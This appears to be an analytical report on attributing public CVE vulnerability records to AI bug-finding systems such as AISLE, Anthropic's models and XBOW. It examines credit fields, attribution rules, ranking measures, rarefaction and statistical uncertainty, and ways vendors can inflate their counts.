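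The queries returned 309 advisories, and Syed could retrieve the CVE records for 303 of them. GitHub had issued 238 of these records, and none had a credits field, though all 238 had a severity score and a CWE type, which are also optional. The result was the same in all six clusters, and the 95% confidence interval for the share with credits runs from 0% to 1.5%. Syed also checked the advisory files that GitHub publishes in bulk and found no credits in any of the 302 available.

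GitHub's omission of credits from its bulk files looks like unfinished engineering work rather than a decision to hide anyone's contribution. A user asked GitHub to add them in January 2023. Two months later, a GitHub employee replied that including them would have made the project "2-3x as much work", so the company had put it off. The CVE format supports credits. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a much smaller CNA, writes its records with a free tool and included credits in all 18 of its records in Syed's sample.

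Syed selected advisories that credit someone, so the sample can't show how often CVE records in general lack credits, but Syed's census of 4,889 records can. The paper gives the census period both as two weeks and as June 1 to August 14, 2026, and the number of records fits two weeks much better. None of the records from GitHub (570), Microsoft (438) or Linux (416) had credits, and these three CNAs wrote 29% of the records in the census. WPScan, Patchstack and Wordfence, which assign CVE numbers to many flaws in WordPress plugins, had credits on all 670 of their records, which made up 29% of all the records with credits.

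A study that relies on the credits field will therefore include many records about WordPress plugins but none written by Microsoft, the Linux kernel or GitHub. This is a particular problem for 2026. Lbath and colleagues traced two thirds of the year's growth in CVE records to six issuers, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel.

When a record has no credits field, the advisories are the remaining place to look for credit, because searching the description doesn't help. Syed searched the descriptions of the 260 sampled records without a credits field for fourteen phrases such as "discovered by" and found none.

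### Filling in the missing finders

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) estimates how access to Mythos Preview affected companies' disclosures, which required identifying who had found each flaw. The CVE List named a finder for 43.4% of the 176,384 records published from January 2024 to October 2026. Mosk raised this to 73.0% by adding the acknowledgments of 17 vendors, two disclosure programmes, three open-source advisory databases, and the "Reported-by" lines that developers put in the code changes that fix a flaw. GitHub's project advisories were especially useful because they named a finder for about 70% of the records that GitHub had issued.

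Mosk then split each credit into the people, teams and tools it named, and gave every record one of four finder types:

- An internal find has a credited finder who works for the affected vendor, or a statement from the vendor that it found the flaw itself.
- A find by another organisation or project has a credit to a team, a person with an affiliation, an AI system or an automated tool.
- A find by an individual researcher has a credit to a person without an affiliation, or to someone anonymous.
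- The finder is unknown if no source names one.

Mosk checked these in order, so an internal find stays internal even if the credit also names an outsider.

This scheme has no separate type for AI systems. Mosk treats Big Sleep as part of Google, so a flaw it finds in Chrome counts as internal, while a flaw it finds in another project's code is grouped with those found by universities and security firms. When a credit includes the phrase "using Claude", Mosk records Claude as an instrument and the people as the finders. The 28 Firefox records in VulnCheck's tracker should therefore count as AI-attributed for Lbath and colleagues, but as the work of seven people for Mosk. Of the 41,299 finders in Mosk's database, only 14 are AI systems.

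Neither approach is wrong. Mosk wanted to know how human researchers responded when large vendors gained access to a better model, and for that purpose someone who uses Claude is still a human researcher. But anyone reusing the data to count AI discoveries would find far too few unless they also used the separate record of instruments.

Internal finds are the hardest to identify, and only 4.0% of the records have explicit evidence of one. Mosk also identified two groups of records that are probably internal finds: 7,186 that a vendor issued and listed in its own advisory without crediting anyone, and 11,742 Linux kernel fixes with no "Reported-by" line. By kernel custom, omitting that line means that the developer who fixed the bug, or a reviewer, found it. Adding both groups raises the internal share to 14.7% and lowers the unknown share from 27.0% to 16.3%.

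The inference about who found these bugs seems reasonable, but it doesn't help much in determining whether they used AI. A kernel developer who notices a bug while reading code leaves the same trace as one who runs an AI system over the code and fixes what it reports.

### How far the totals move

The published totals for 2026 differ by a factor of more than 50:

| Count | Evidence accepted | Period | Records |
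|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's first list | Credit to Anthropic or its collaborators | To mid-April 2026 | 40 |
| Sonatype | Explicit attribution to AI in an advisory, CVE record or authoritative post | January 1 to April 22, 2026 | 60–65 |
| Garrity's combined data | VulnCheck's tracker and a dataset from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative | To mid-2026 | 1,061 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Credit or published list that names an LLM-based system or its operator | January to October 2026 | 2,290 |

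Some of this is growth, since the periods differ and far more flaws became public later in the year. But the rule makes a large difference even on a single date. Sonatype attributed about 31 records to Anthropic, 26 to AISLE, three to XBOW and two to everyone else. AISLE claimed at the time that outsiders had validated more than 180 of its CVE records. Sonatype classed the rest as "alleged" because it doesn't accept a company's own total as evidence. Under the list rule, AISLE would have had about seven times as many records and been far ahead of Anthropic instead of slightly behind.

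Sonatype was right to be cautious about totals. If a company publishes the CVE number of every flaw it claims, however, anyone can open the records and check whether the credits name its staff. They can't do this for a claim of "180+" flaws without CVE numbers. Using a company's list to attribute flaws is reasonable as long as the evaluator applies it to individual records and checks how many in a sample have a supporting advisory or credit.

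The total also depends on how thoroughly someone searches, perhaps as much as on the attribution rule. VulnCheck and Sonatype published their lists of Anthropic's findings about a week apart, but the lists share only 29 CVE records, 28 in Firefox and one in FreeBSD. Sonatype's list also includes three Firefox records that came out after VulnCheck's post and a Linux flaw that VulnCheck's list omits. It omits all 11 records that VulnCheck found for wolfSSL, NGINX and OpenSSL, although nine of them name Claude in the credit and clearly meet Sonatype's own definition.

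The count by Lbath and colleagues suggests that Sonatype missed many more. January 2026 had 4,302 CVE records. If February and March had at least as many, 2.4% of the first quarter's records would be more than 300. Sonatype counted at most 65 over a slightly longer period. AISLE's uncounted claims could account for around half of the difference. Sonatype presumably missed most of the rest because it compiled its list from advisories, release notes and research posts and didn't search the whole CVE List.

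### Errors in both directions

The company rule can count human work as AI work. Carlini works at Anthropic and often uses Claude, so it's a fair guess that he used it to find the wolfSSL flaw CVE-2026-5194. But Claude isn't named in the credit, and an experienced security researcher can also find a bug without AI. The same uncertainty applies to every credit to a person at AISLE.

The company rule does not work for large companies. Google operates Big Sleep, but it also employs human researchers at Project Zero and the security firm Mandiant, so a credit to "Google" is little evidence of whether AI was involved. The rule is usable only when a company's security findings come mainly from an AI system. Even then, it would be better to report separately the records that depend on it.

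Unreported AI use causes the opposite error, and there are signs that it is common:

- Sunkavally says he always starts with Claude. Any recent credit in his name may therefore involve AI, whether or not he wrote about the flaw.
- Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July 2026 update and credited AI discovery for the surge, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Microsoft's CVE records in Syed's census had no credits, so a search of the credits field would probably find none of these flaws.
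- Palo Alto Networks said that it had used Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber to find vulnerabilities. Garrity found that it had issued 37% more CVE records than a year earlier.
- GitHub's CVE records were up 476%, and the company told Garrity that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume. If AI caused much of this increase, as Garrity thinks likely, most of the AI use came from many separate people and not from a few well-known AI companies.

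Lbath and colleagues found that 70% of the credits in 2026 went to finders who had not been credited in any earlier record since 2018, up from 51% in 2025. They take this as a sign that AI has made vulnerability discovery accessible to newcomers. If they are right, thousands of credits that appear to be for human work alone went to people who relied on an AI system.

The undercount is probably much larger than the overcount. The overcount can be at most 2,290, the total number of records attributed to AI. Microsoft's July update alone covered more than a quarter as many flaws, and about 51,000 records from the first ten months of 2026 list no finder. Nobody knows how many of these involved AI, but if just 5% did, the undercount would exceed the largest possible overcount.

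These errors don't affect all systems equally. AISLE runs its own platform, reports its own findings and has a commercial reason to publicise them. Anthropic and OpenAI do the same for their own teams' findings, but many other people use their models to look for bugs, and most of them have no reason to mention the model in a credit. Unreported use therefore lowers the count for frontier models more than for specialised tools. The company rule probably inflates the count for specialised tools more, because their credits tend to name people and a company. Both errors bias a comparison towards specialised tools, while the system rule on its own biases it towards frontier models.

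### Model, harness or operator

Even when everyone agrees that AI found a flaw, it may be unclear which system to credit. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline in which Wiz Research, a team at a security company, discovered a PHP vulnerability in August 2026 "using Wiz Atlas, Gemini 4 Argon, and GPT-5.6 Sol". Google makes Gemini and OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 Sol, so the finding could count for Wiz, Google, OpenAI or all three. The timeline doesn't list what each system contributed.

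Whether to credit a vulnerability to the model or to the whole system depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone choosing a model to build on needs to evaluate the model itself, while someone buying a security product needs to evaluate the whole product. CVE records are poorly suited to evaluating the model itself, and controlled experiments that change only the model or only the harness are much better.

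For counts based on CVE records, the most practical choice is to attribute each flaw to the operator, meaning the person or organisation that ran the system and reported the flaw. Credits usually name the operator, and a record reflects the operator's whole setup. This would move the nine Calif.io records in VulnCheck's tracker from Anthropic to Calif.io and leave Anthropic with 31 of its 40, including the OpenSSL record it shares with AISLE. Horizon3.ai would get credit for the ActiveMQ flaw. An evaluator could still note "Claude" beside all of these and publish a second count by model, with a warning that it omits most flaws found by people who used Claude without saying so.

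The drawback of counting by operator is that a laboratory gets no credit for what its model does when other people use it, and Sunkavally's account suggests that the model can do most of the work in such cases. Anyone who thinks the model matters most will find this count unfair to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the available records can't prove them wrong.

Lbath and colleagues recommend that coordinators, bounty programmes and funders have records name the tool that found a vulnerability. The CVE format already allows this, since "tool" is one of its credit roles. Apache could list Sunkavally as the finder of the ActiveMQ flaw and Claude as the tool. The flaw would then count under the system rule without anyone having to look for his account of it. The credit still wouldn't show how much of the work Claude did.

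## Turning attributed records into rankings

Once an evaluator has chosen an attribution rule and listed the CVE records for each AI system, ranking the systems still requires a choice of what to add up. That choice can decide the winner. Take two invented tools:

- Tool A has 10 records in six projects. Four are High and six are Medium. A's operator always works with two partner firms, so every record credits three finders.
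- Tool B has four records in two projects. Three are Critical and one is High, and each credits only B's operator.

Tools A and B have each found four types of flaw. A has 4, 3, 2 and 1 records of its types, and B has one of each of its own. All four of A's types are in the Top 25, MITRE's annual list of the software weaknesses it considers most dangerous, but only two of B's are.

One of the measures below is a severity-weighted sum, which requires a point value for each severity level. Bug bounty platforms use such values in their leaderboards. HackenProof's *Points Guide* gives 10 points for a Low flaw, 30 for Medium, 50 for High and 100 for Critical. Secuna gives 4 for Medium, 6 for High and 16 for Critical.

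| Measure | How to compute it | Tool A | Tool B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | Number of records | 10 | 4 | A |
| Fractional count | Sum of 1/N over the records, where N is the number of finders credited | 3.33 | 4 | B |
| Critical records | Number with a CVSS score of 9 or above | 0 | 3 | B |
| Severity-weighted sum (HackenProof's points) | Sum of the points for each record | 380 | 350 | A |
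| Severity-weighted sum (Secuna's points) | Sum of the points for each record | 48 | 54 | B |
| Distinct projects | Number of different projects affected | 6 | 2 | A |
| Distinct CWE types | Number of different types found | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Top 25 coverage | Top 25 types found, divided by 25 | 16% | 8% | A |

The raw count rewards volume, because a crash in a library that hardly anyone uses counts as much as remote code execution in FreeBSD. The main advantage of the raw count is that anyone with the list of records can check it.

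The fractional count gives each of a record's N credited finders 1/N of the record, so a joint finding adds one to the total instead of one per finder. Mosk uses it for human researchers, but an evaluator of AI systems also has to decide whether N counts people or organisations. The OpenSSL record CVE-2026-28386 credits two people from AISLE and one from Anthropic, so AISLE gets two thirds of it if N counts people and half if N counts organisations. The measure also discourages sharing credit, because an operator with two equally credited partners could triple its score for a record by leaving their names out.

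Counting Critical records rewards finding serious flaws, but it also rewards getting a high score from whoever assigns it. Drawing on their experience of maintaining two vulnerability databases, Christey and Martin (2013) noted in *Buying Into the Bias* that analysts frequently score a vague report for the worst possible impact, so a finder could gain by leaving out details. Evaluators should also say whose scores they used. Lbath and colleagues use the issuer's score if there is one, otherwise CISA's, and the NVD's if neither exists.

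A severity-weighted sum includes flaws that score below 9, but the weights are arbitrary. A Critical flaw is worth 3.3 Medium flaws at HackenProof and 4 at Secuna, and switching between the two scales changes the leader in the table. Even with steep weights, a large number of less severe flaws can still outweigh the Critical ones. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports that the company's submissions to bug bounty programmes over 90 days in 2025 included 54 Critical, 242 High, 524 Medium and 65 Low flaws. On HackenProof's scale, the Medium flaws would contribute 15,720 points and the Critical ones 5,400.

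Counting distinct projects favors tools that find flaws in many projects, if the evaluator defines a project sensibly. Product databases list the operating systems that an application runs on, so a flaw in Chrome can also appear under Windows and macOS. Mosk assigned such flaws only to the application's vendor, which removed 3,036 records from Microsoft's total and 2,244 from Apple's. The missing credits that Syed found could also remove much of the project count for a tool that works on many small projects hosted on GitHub.

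The two measures of type coverage reward variety to the extent that the CWE labels are correct. Top 25 coverage does not count types outside the list or additional flaws of a type already found.

### Type coverage and the number of records

A and B both cover four distinct types, but A needed 10 records to do so and B needed only four. Each additional record can add a new type, though later records mostly repeat common ones. A tool with 500 records will usually cover more types than a tool with 50, even if both find each type in the same proportions. Top 25 coverage also tends to rise with the number of records.

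Ecologists deal with this when they compare the number of species at two sites, since a surveyor who catches more insects will usually record more species. *STADS* (2018) applies the same idea to software testing, with bugs or vulnerabilities as the species and test inputs as the survey sample. One of the ecologists' solutions is rarefaction, which estimates how many types the larger collection would contain if it were as small as the other one. *Application of Phytosociological Information*, a study of protected areas, uses a formula that Hurlbert proposed in 1971:

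E[S_n] = sum over types i of [1 − C(N − N_i, n) / C(N, n)]

Here N is the tool's total number of records, N_i is the number of those records that are of type i, and n is the number of records to keep. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n records from N. The fraction is the probability that a random choice of n records contains none of type i. One minus the fraction is the probability that type i appears at least once, and the sum of these probabilities is the expected number of types among the n records kept.

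To compare A with B, set n to 4. There are C(10, 4) = 210 ways to choose four of A's records.

| A's records of the type | Choices that miss the type | Probability that it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | C(6, 4) = 15 | 1 − 15/210 = 0.929 |
| 3 | C(7, 4) = 35 | 1 − 35/210 = 0.833 |
| 2 | C(8, 4) = 70 | 1 − 70/210 = 0.667 |
| 1 | C(9, 4) = 126 | 1 − 126/210 = 0.400 |

The probabilities add up to about 2.83. B has only four records, so choosing four takes all of them and its score stays at 4, which now puts it in the lead.

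This is weak evidence that B really finds a wider variety of flaws. There are 210 ways to choose four of A's records, and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of them include all four types. Four records drawn at random from A's would therefore match B's result about 11% of the time.

The gap between tools' scores also depends on n. With n = 1, every tool scores exactly 1. With n = 2, A scores 1.78 and B scores 2, a much smaller gap than at n = 4. *How does variation in total and relative abundance contribute to gradients* explains this effect for species. Small samples contain mostly the common ones, while larger samples also pick up the rare ones. Since n can't be larger than the smallest collection, including a tool with very few records makes the other tools harder to tell apart. It's better to plot each tool's score for every n its collection allows and leave out tools with only a handful of records.

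*On species richness and rarefaction* describes the alternative of comparing samples that are equally complete rather than equally large. One standard estimate of completeness is the share of records whose type appears more than once. For A this is 90%, because only one of its 10 records has a type that no other record shares. For B it is 0%, because its four records are all of different types. B may be able to find many more types, but these four records are almost no help in estimating how many.

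Rarefaction also assumes that the records are like random draws, but findings from AI systems often arrive in batches from one project. *Using museum specimens to estimate broad-scale species richness* found that when members of the same species tend to occur close together, simple rarefaction gives higher estimates than a method that accounts for location. A batch of similar bugs from one browser could have the same effect, because sampling a tool's records at random mixes projects more than the tool's actual work did. Drawing whole projects at random instead of single records would reduce this problem.

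Rarefaction also doesn't correct for which code a tool analyzes. A system that analyzes only operating system code written in C won't find many SQL injections, no matter how many records it has.

Ranking tools by rarefied coverage alone would also be a bad idea, because A's operator could raise the tool's score from 2.83 to 4 by publishing one record of each type and keeping the other six secret. Evaluators should always show the raw count next to the rarefied score.

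### Time windows and publication lag

Which organization ranks first can depend on the dates counted as well as the measure used. In Sonatype's data for early 2026, AISLE had 19 records in January and Anthropic had none. In February, Anthropic had 22 and AISLE had four. AISLE would have led a cumulative ranking at the end of February by 23 to 22, but Anthropic would have led by 29 to 26 at the end of March.

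Most of these swings came from a few software releases. All 22 of Anthropic's February records were for flaws fixed in Firefox 148, and 17 of AISLE's 19 January records came from one OpenSSL release and one curl release. Some vendors publish updates on a fixed schedule, monthly for Microsoft and quarterly for Oracle. A ranking made the day before an Oracle update could miss three months of findings in Oracle's software.

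The lag between finding a flaw and publishing it causes larger errors. In April 2026, Sonatype compared its 60 to 65 public records with more than 3,200 flaws that companies said they had found but not yet published. It assumed that Anthropic's disclosure policy would make most of these public within 135 days (90 for a fix, plus up to 45 more). It projected over 3,500 public records by September 5 and wrote that a shortfall would mean Anthropic's claim of "thousands" was inflated.

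The shortfall was large. Even by the end of October, the count by Lbath and colleagues for all AI systems together had reached only 2,290. But Sonatype's conclusion doesn't follow from this, because the 90 days start when a finding reaches the maintainer, and by late May Anthropic had reported only about 7% of its candidates. Even a reported flaw may never get its own CVE record.

A fairer comparison would follow findings from the same period until nearly all of them had had time to become public. Outsiders don't usually know when a company reported a flaw, but CVE records include the date the CNA reserved the identifier. Mosk explains that this typically happens when the issuer accepts a report or confirms a flaw, so the gap between reservation and publication is a lower bound on the time from discovery to disclosure. When measuring attacks within two months of publication, Mosk avoids a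 similar problem by leaving out records that had been public for less than two months.

An evaluator could do the same for rankings by counting only records with reservation dates at least 135 days before the count. This would put the ranking out of date by that much, which is a drawback when companies release new models every few months. It also wouldn't help with flaws that went a long time before anyone reserved an identifier for them.

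### Budgets and targets

Companies spend very different amounts on looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, according to Mosk, and few sellers of specialised tools could match this. A larger total of attributed records may therefore reflect higher spending more than a better system.

Even if companies published their budgets, ranking tools by records per dollar would tend to favor tools that were used less, because flaws usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Suppose a tool finds 10 flaws with its first $10,000 and another 20 with the next $90,000. Its rate falls from one flaw per $1,000 at the smaller budget to 0.3 per $1,000 over the full $100,000, although the tool has not changed. A better comparison would plot flaws found against money spent for each tool and compare the tools at the same budget, which should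 include the cost of reviewers' time.

Companies also point their tools at different targets. Mosk quotes Anthropic's researchers saying they concentrated on memory corruption because such flaws "can be validated with relative ease". XBOW had hundreds of thousands of potential targets on HackerOne, and built a scoring system to pick the ones with the best return on investment. The system considered factors such as login forms, the number of reachable pages, and whether a firewall protected the site. Both choices are sensible ways to find many flaws with limited resources, but they make a company's count of flaws depend on how well it chose its targets as well as how well its system searched them.

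### How certain a small count can be

Comparing how many public records each tool has involves no sampling error. Uncertainty arises when someone uses those counts to judge which tool is better and will find more vulnerabilities in future.

In the simplest model, each tool finds flaws independently at a constant rate, so the number found in a period follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval for the underlying rate is then 4.8 to 18.4 per period for A, which has 10 records, and 1.1 to 10.2 for B, which has four. If the two tools were equally productive, 14 records would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time. B's 3–0 lead in Critical records is even weaker evidence of a difference, because three records would all go to the same tool 25% of the time if both were equally likely to find each one.

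The same calculation for Sonatype's totals of about 31 records for Anthropic and 26 for AISLE shows that two equally productive systems would differ by five or more records about 60% of the time. A lead that small does not show which system is better.

The real uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest because records often come in batches. Anthropic's 22 records in Firefox 148 came from one collaboration with one vendor, and in some ways are closer to one observation than to 22. A simple way to allow for this is to resample whole projects many times, recompute the ranking each time, and report how often each tool comes first. Reporting that "Tool A leads in 70% of resamples" is more honest than reporting that "Tool A is first". This method doesn't work well for a tool with only two or three projects, but that isn't enough evidence for a ranking anyway.

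Estimates from larger datasets can still be imprecise. Lbath and colleagues estimate that records crediting a system based on a large language model grew by a factor of 8.8 a year between July 2025 and September 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 14.8.

Having many measures also makes selective reporting easier. If a table has eight rows, a company can usually find one that it leads, and it has a strong incentive to advertise that one. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the measures before looking at the data and publishing all of them.

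### Splitting flaws and picking easy targets

A finder can try to raise its count by getting more records for the same flaws. One database may give 10 vulnerabilities a single identifier while another gives each its own, a problem Christey and Martin call abstraction bias. In the invented example, splitting each of B's three Critical flaws into three records would give B 10 records, the same as A, and nine of B's would be Critical. B's fractional count and severity-weighted sum would also rise. Its number of projects would not change, nor would its number of types unless the new records had different CWE labels.

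The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* limit this by tying identifiers to fixes. Flaws that a developer can fix independently should get separate identifiers. A buffer overflow that happens only when an integer overflows should share an identifier with the integer overflow. If a CNA can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable, it should assign one identifier. But if it can't tell whether two affected products share the vulnerable code, it should assign separate ones.

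The rules still leave room for judgement. Suppose an AI system finds ten functions that each fail to check the length of their input. Each function could have its own one-line fix, so ten records seem to be allowed. But if the maintainer instead adds one check to a routine that all ten functions call, a single record makes more sense.

In most cases the software's own CNA makes this decision, and the finder can influence it only by choosing how many reports to send. AISLE and Anthropic have more control over any records they issue themselves, so there is good reason to check those records for splitting, but this isn't evidence that either company does it.

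Researchers can pick easy targets without a CNA's cooperation. Christey and Martin describe two researchers who were among the top disclosers of 2012 and 2013 largely because they found flaws in a single product. In August 2008, another researcher used a basic but effective search method and caused a significant spike in the statistics for one type of flaw. Neither case involved AI, but an AI system could do the same on a larger scale by running one simple check over thousands of abandoned plugins.

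Counting distinct projects would make this strategy more rewarding, since each plugin adds a project. Weighting by severity wouldn't necessarily discourage it either. The CVSS base score describes how bad a flaw is for a system that runs the software and doesn't depend on how many people run it. A Critical flaw in a plugin with 50 users would get the same points as one in a plugin with five million.

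One defence is to count only flaws in a fixed list of widely used projects, chosen before anyone sees the results. This would leave out useful work on smaller software, so it is better for comparing skill than for measuring how much good each system has done.

### XBOW's lead on HackerOne

The best-known ranking of an AI vulnerability finder didn't use CVE records. In June 2025, XBOW announced that it had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. HackerOne co-founder Prins wrote in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that the lead was "measured by reputation", which is HackerOne's own points system. HackerOne explained when it introduced country leaderboards that they include only hackers who choose to list a country in their profile, so XBOW's claim didn't cover everyone in the US. But Waisman (2025) reports in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW also came first globally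 for the second quarter of 2025. XBOW then stopped trying to climb the leaderboard and turned to testing customers' software before release.

HackerOne's *Reputation* page gives the current points:

- A report earns 7 points when a programme accepts it for action ("triaged") or resolves it. It loses them if the programme later closes it without resolving it.
- A duplicate of a resolved report earns 2 points if the finder sent it before the original became public.
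- An "informative" report, which a programme finds valid as information but doesn't act on, earns nothing.
- A report that is "not applicable" costs 5 points, and spam costs 10.
- A bounty earns another 10, 15, 25 or 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average bounty.

Unlike the seven measures in the table of invented tools, reputation subtracts points for bad reports. This is an improvement, but the penalty is small. Ignoring bounties, a report with probability p of being valid is worth 7p − 5(1 − p) points on average if every failure counts as not applicable. This is positive whenever p is above 5/12, or about 42%, so a tool that is wrong more than half the time can still gain points by submitting everything it finds.

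XBOW's results show how a large number of reports can add up to a high score under this system. Of its nearly 1,060 reports, programmes had resolved 130 and triaged 303 by June 2025. Another 208 were duplicates, 209 were informative and 36 were not applicable, and the rest were new or awaiting review. Under the current rules, the 433 resolved and triaged reports would earn up to 3,031 points before bounties, and the 209 informative reports would not reduce that total. Of these points, 2,121 would come from the triaged reports, mostly from programmes that had acknowledged the flaw but had not resolved it.

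Scoring by bounty also favours volume. A valid report with the smallest bounty bonus earns 17 points and one with the largest earns 57, so four minor findings outscore one exceptional finding. Since the bonus depends on each programme's average bounty, a hacker can also gain by choosing programmes that usually pay little.

HackerOne handles splitting better than a count of CVE records would. If a programme closes a report as a duplicate of one by the same hacker, the duplicate loses its 7 points. HackerOne also credits shared work more generously than a fractional count would, because every collaborator gets the full points for a valid report and only the bounty points depend on their share.

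The platform also publishes two averages that depend less on volume. Signal measures how often a hacker's reports are valid, and Impact is the average reputation per bounty. But according to HackerOne's *Signal and Impact*, Signal ignores duplicates, informative reports and reports the hacker closes without a decision from the programme. Nearly all of XBOW's unsuccessful reports fell into these groups, since its own team had closed most of the 36 that were not applicable. Its Signal could therefore have been close to the maximum even though programmes had resolved or triaged only about 41% of its reports.

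XBOW's lead is still good evidence that an AI system, with staff reviewing its reports before submission, could find large numbers of flaws that real companies cared about in live websites. XBOW said it had no backlog of reports from earlier quarters, which would have earned it additional points as programmes processed them. The lead is much weaker evidence that XBOW was a better hacker than the humans below it, because a company with an automated system was competing against individuals on total output.

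HackerOne seems to have agreed that this was an odd comparison. Its *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced separate listings for individuals and AI-powered collectives. In it, Prins said that automated hackers did well on flaws with predictable behaviour, such as cross-site scripting, while individual researchers still found most of the high-impact ones. The announcement gave no figures for this claim, and HackerOne makes its money from bounty programmes that rely on those researchers.

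### AISLE's claim about a Berkeley scoreboard

Stanislav Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, has said that a UC Berkeley scoreboard with eight categories puts AISLE ahead of Anthropic in four: total zero-days with CVE records, critical zero-days, coverage of CWE types, and coverage of the CWE Top 25. Without adjustment, all four measures tend to rise with the number of records, so they shouldn't count as four independent reasons to think AISLE's system is better.

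## How many vulnerabilities, in how many projects

AISLE has more published CVE records than any other AI system with a known total. On October 14, 2026, AISLE said it had passed 500, in more than 100 codebases. Anthropic's dashboard listed 95 in early November. But Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects by then, and most of what its models have found isn't public, so AISLE's lead depends on counting published records.

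The table below gives the latest figures for eight systems. ZeroPath, a code-security company, keeps its own tally. Lbath and colleagues counted the Big Sleep findings in Google's public issue tracker. Codex Security is OpenAI's vulnerability-finding tool, formerly called Aardvark. Microsoft's MDASH and a newer OpenAI effort called Daybreak both date from May 2026, according to CyberScoop (2026). Cells are blank where there is no reliable figure.

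| System | Date | Reported flaws | Confirmed flaws | CVE records | Projects | Software searched | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | October 14, 2026 | | | Over 500 | Over 100 | Open-source libraries, servers and web applications | AISLE: records it attributes to its system |
| XBOW | June 2025 | 1,060 | 433 | | | Websites in bug bounty programmes | XBOW: confirmed means triaged or resolved |
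| ZeroPath | Mid-2026 | 72 | 47 | 13 | | Open-source software | ZeroPath: confirmed means fixed |
| depthfirst | | | | | | Open-source software | |
| Google's Big Sleep | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | | | Mainly open-source software | Lbath and colleagues: confirmed means fixed |
| Anthropic's models | November 2, 2026 | 5,087 | 1,862 | 95 public, 230 assigned | 680 with a report, 42 with a public CVE record | Open-source software | Anthropic: confirmed means an outside firm checked it before the report |
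| OpenAI's Codex Security | March 2026 | | | 10 | | Open-source software | OpenAI's claim, recorded by Sonatype |
| Microsoft's MDASH | | | | | | Microsoft's own products | |

Some of these figures are older than they look. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) already gave OpenAI's total as 10, so that total probably hadn't been updated for months when Sonatype used it. XBOW's cell for CVE records is blank because Sonatype's count of three, all in Microsoft services, is from April, and XBOW's *Advisories* now also lists flaws in Chrome and the Linux kernel.

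ZeroPath's total may be slightly too low. GCVE's *Vulnerability Credits*, a search page in a public vulnerability database, lists 14 advisories that credit "ZeroPath" and four more that credit its staff. Some of these could describe the same flaw or have no CVE number. Either way, the company's count is close to the outside one.

### AISLE's lead in CVE records

AISLE's total was probably around 650 vulnerabilities by early November. Its list has 142 records for that month, on top of the 500 it had announced in October. Adding the list's 429 records from June onwards to AISLE's earlier claim of more than 225, which The Next Web (2026) reported in June, gives a similar total. Both calculations rely on AISLE's own attributions, but outsiders can look up each record.

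Anthropic's count of 95 is too low because its dashboard doesn't list the 31 Firefox records that credit people "using Claude". Adding them gives 126 records in 43 projects. The true total is probably higher, because VulnCheck had traced 126 to Anthropic by July, before some of the dashboard's records came out. But even if all 230 identifiers assigned so far became public, Anthropic would have well under half as many CVE records as AISLE.

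This doesn't mean that specialised tools as a group are ahead of frontier systems. ZeroPath has 13 records by its own count, and the totals for XBOW and depthfirst are unknown. Without AISLE, the frontier systems would be ahead on the known figures, almost entirely because of Anthropic, so comparing the two groups mostly means comparing AISLE with Anthropic.

The groups also overlap. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes NOVA, a system Palo Alto Networks' researchers built by running several frontier models inside their own harness. NOVA's findings could go in either group.

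AISLE and Anthropic together don't account for most AI-attributed records. AISLE had just over 100 CVE records at the start of 2026, so it gained roughly 400 by the end of October. Adding at least 126 for Anthropic gives around a quarter of the 2,290 that Lbath and colleagues attribute to AI for the same period. They don't publish totals by system, but they report that these records come from a few dozen organisations each quarter. A ranking of eight well-known systems could therefore miss another system with a large total.

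Including Anthropic's 503 GHSA identifiers would narrow or even reverse the gap, but AISLE's list covers only CVE records, so there is no equivalent number for AISLE.

### Which system covers more projects

The order changes for distinct projects only if a project counts as soon as someone sends it a report. Anthropic has 680 projects by that count, and AISLE doesn't publish a comparable figure. If a project counts only once it has a public CVE record, AISLE leads with more than 100 projects to Anthropic's 43.

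The second comparison is fairer because it applies the same test to both companies, but it still leaves out a lot of work. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (2026) mentions several hundred discoveries in projects that don't assign CVE numbers, and many of Anthropic's 680 projects may never publish an advisory.

The number of projects in which AISLE has found vulnerabilities has grown more slowly than the number of vulnerabilities. In January, it had over 100 records in more than 30 projects. By early September, it listed 381 in 105 projects, and in mid-October it still described the number of projects only as more than 100. Much of its recent growth therefore seems to come from finding more vulnerabilities in projects where it had already found some.

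The two companies' records mostly cover different software. Only five of the projects in Anthropic's list also appear in AISLE's list since June: FreeBSD, Gitea, ImageMagick, OpenSSL and Wireshark. Both lists contain many libraries and servers written in C. AISLE's has many components that Linux distributions use for administration, such as sssd, cockpit and FreeIPA. Anthropic's has more encryption software and several publishing and chat platforms, including Joomla, Ghost and Rocket.Chat. The totals could easily differ because the projects each company chose contained different numbers of undiscovered flaws.

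Patch the Planet works on fewer projects than Anthropic, but in more depth. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases, with 1,357 confirmed. That is about 29 reports per codebase, while Anthropic averages between seven and eight.

### How much comes from a few codebases

Both companies' totals depend heavily on a few projects. AISLE's shares below are approximate.

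| List | Records | Largest project | Three largest together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, June to October 2026 | 287 | curl, 10% | 26% |
| AISLE, June to early November 2026 | 429 | FFmpeg, 33% | 46% |
| Anthropic's dashboard | 95 | wolfSSL, 14% | 39% |
| Anthropic's dashboard plus Firefox | 126 | Firefox, 25% | 44% |

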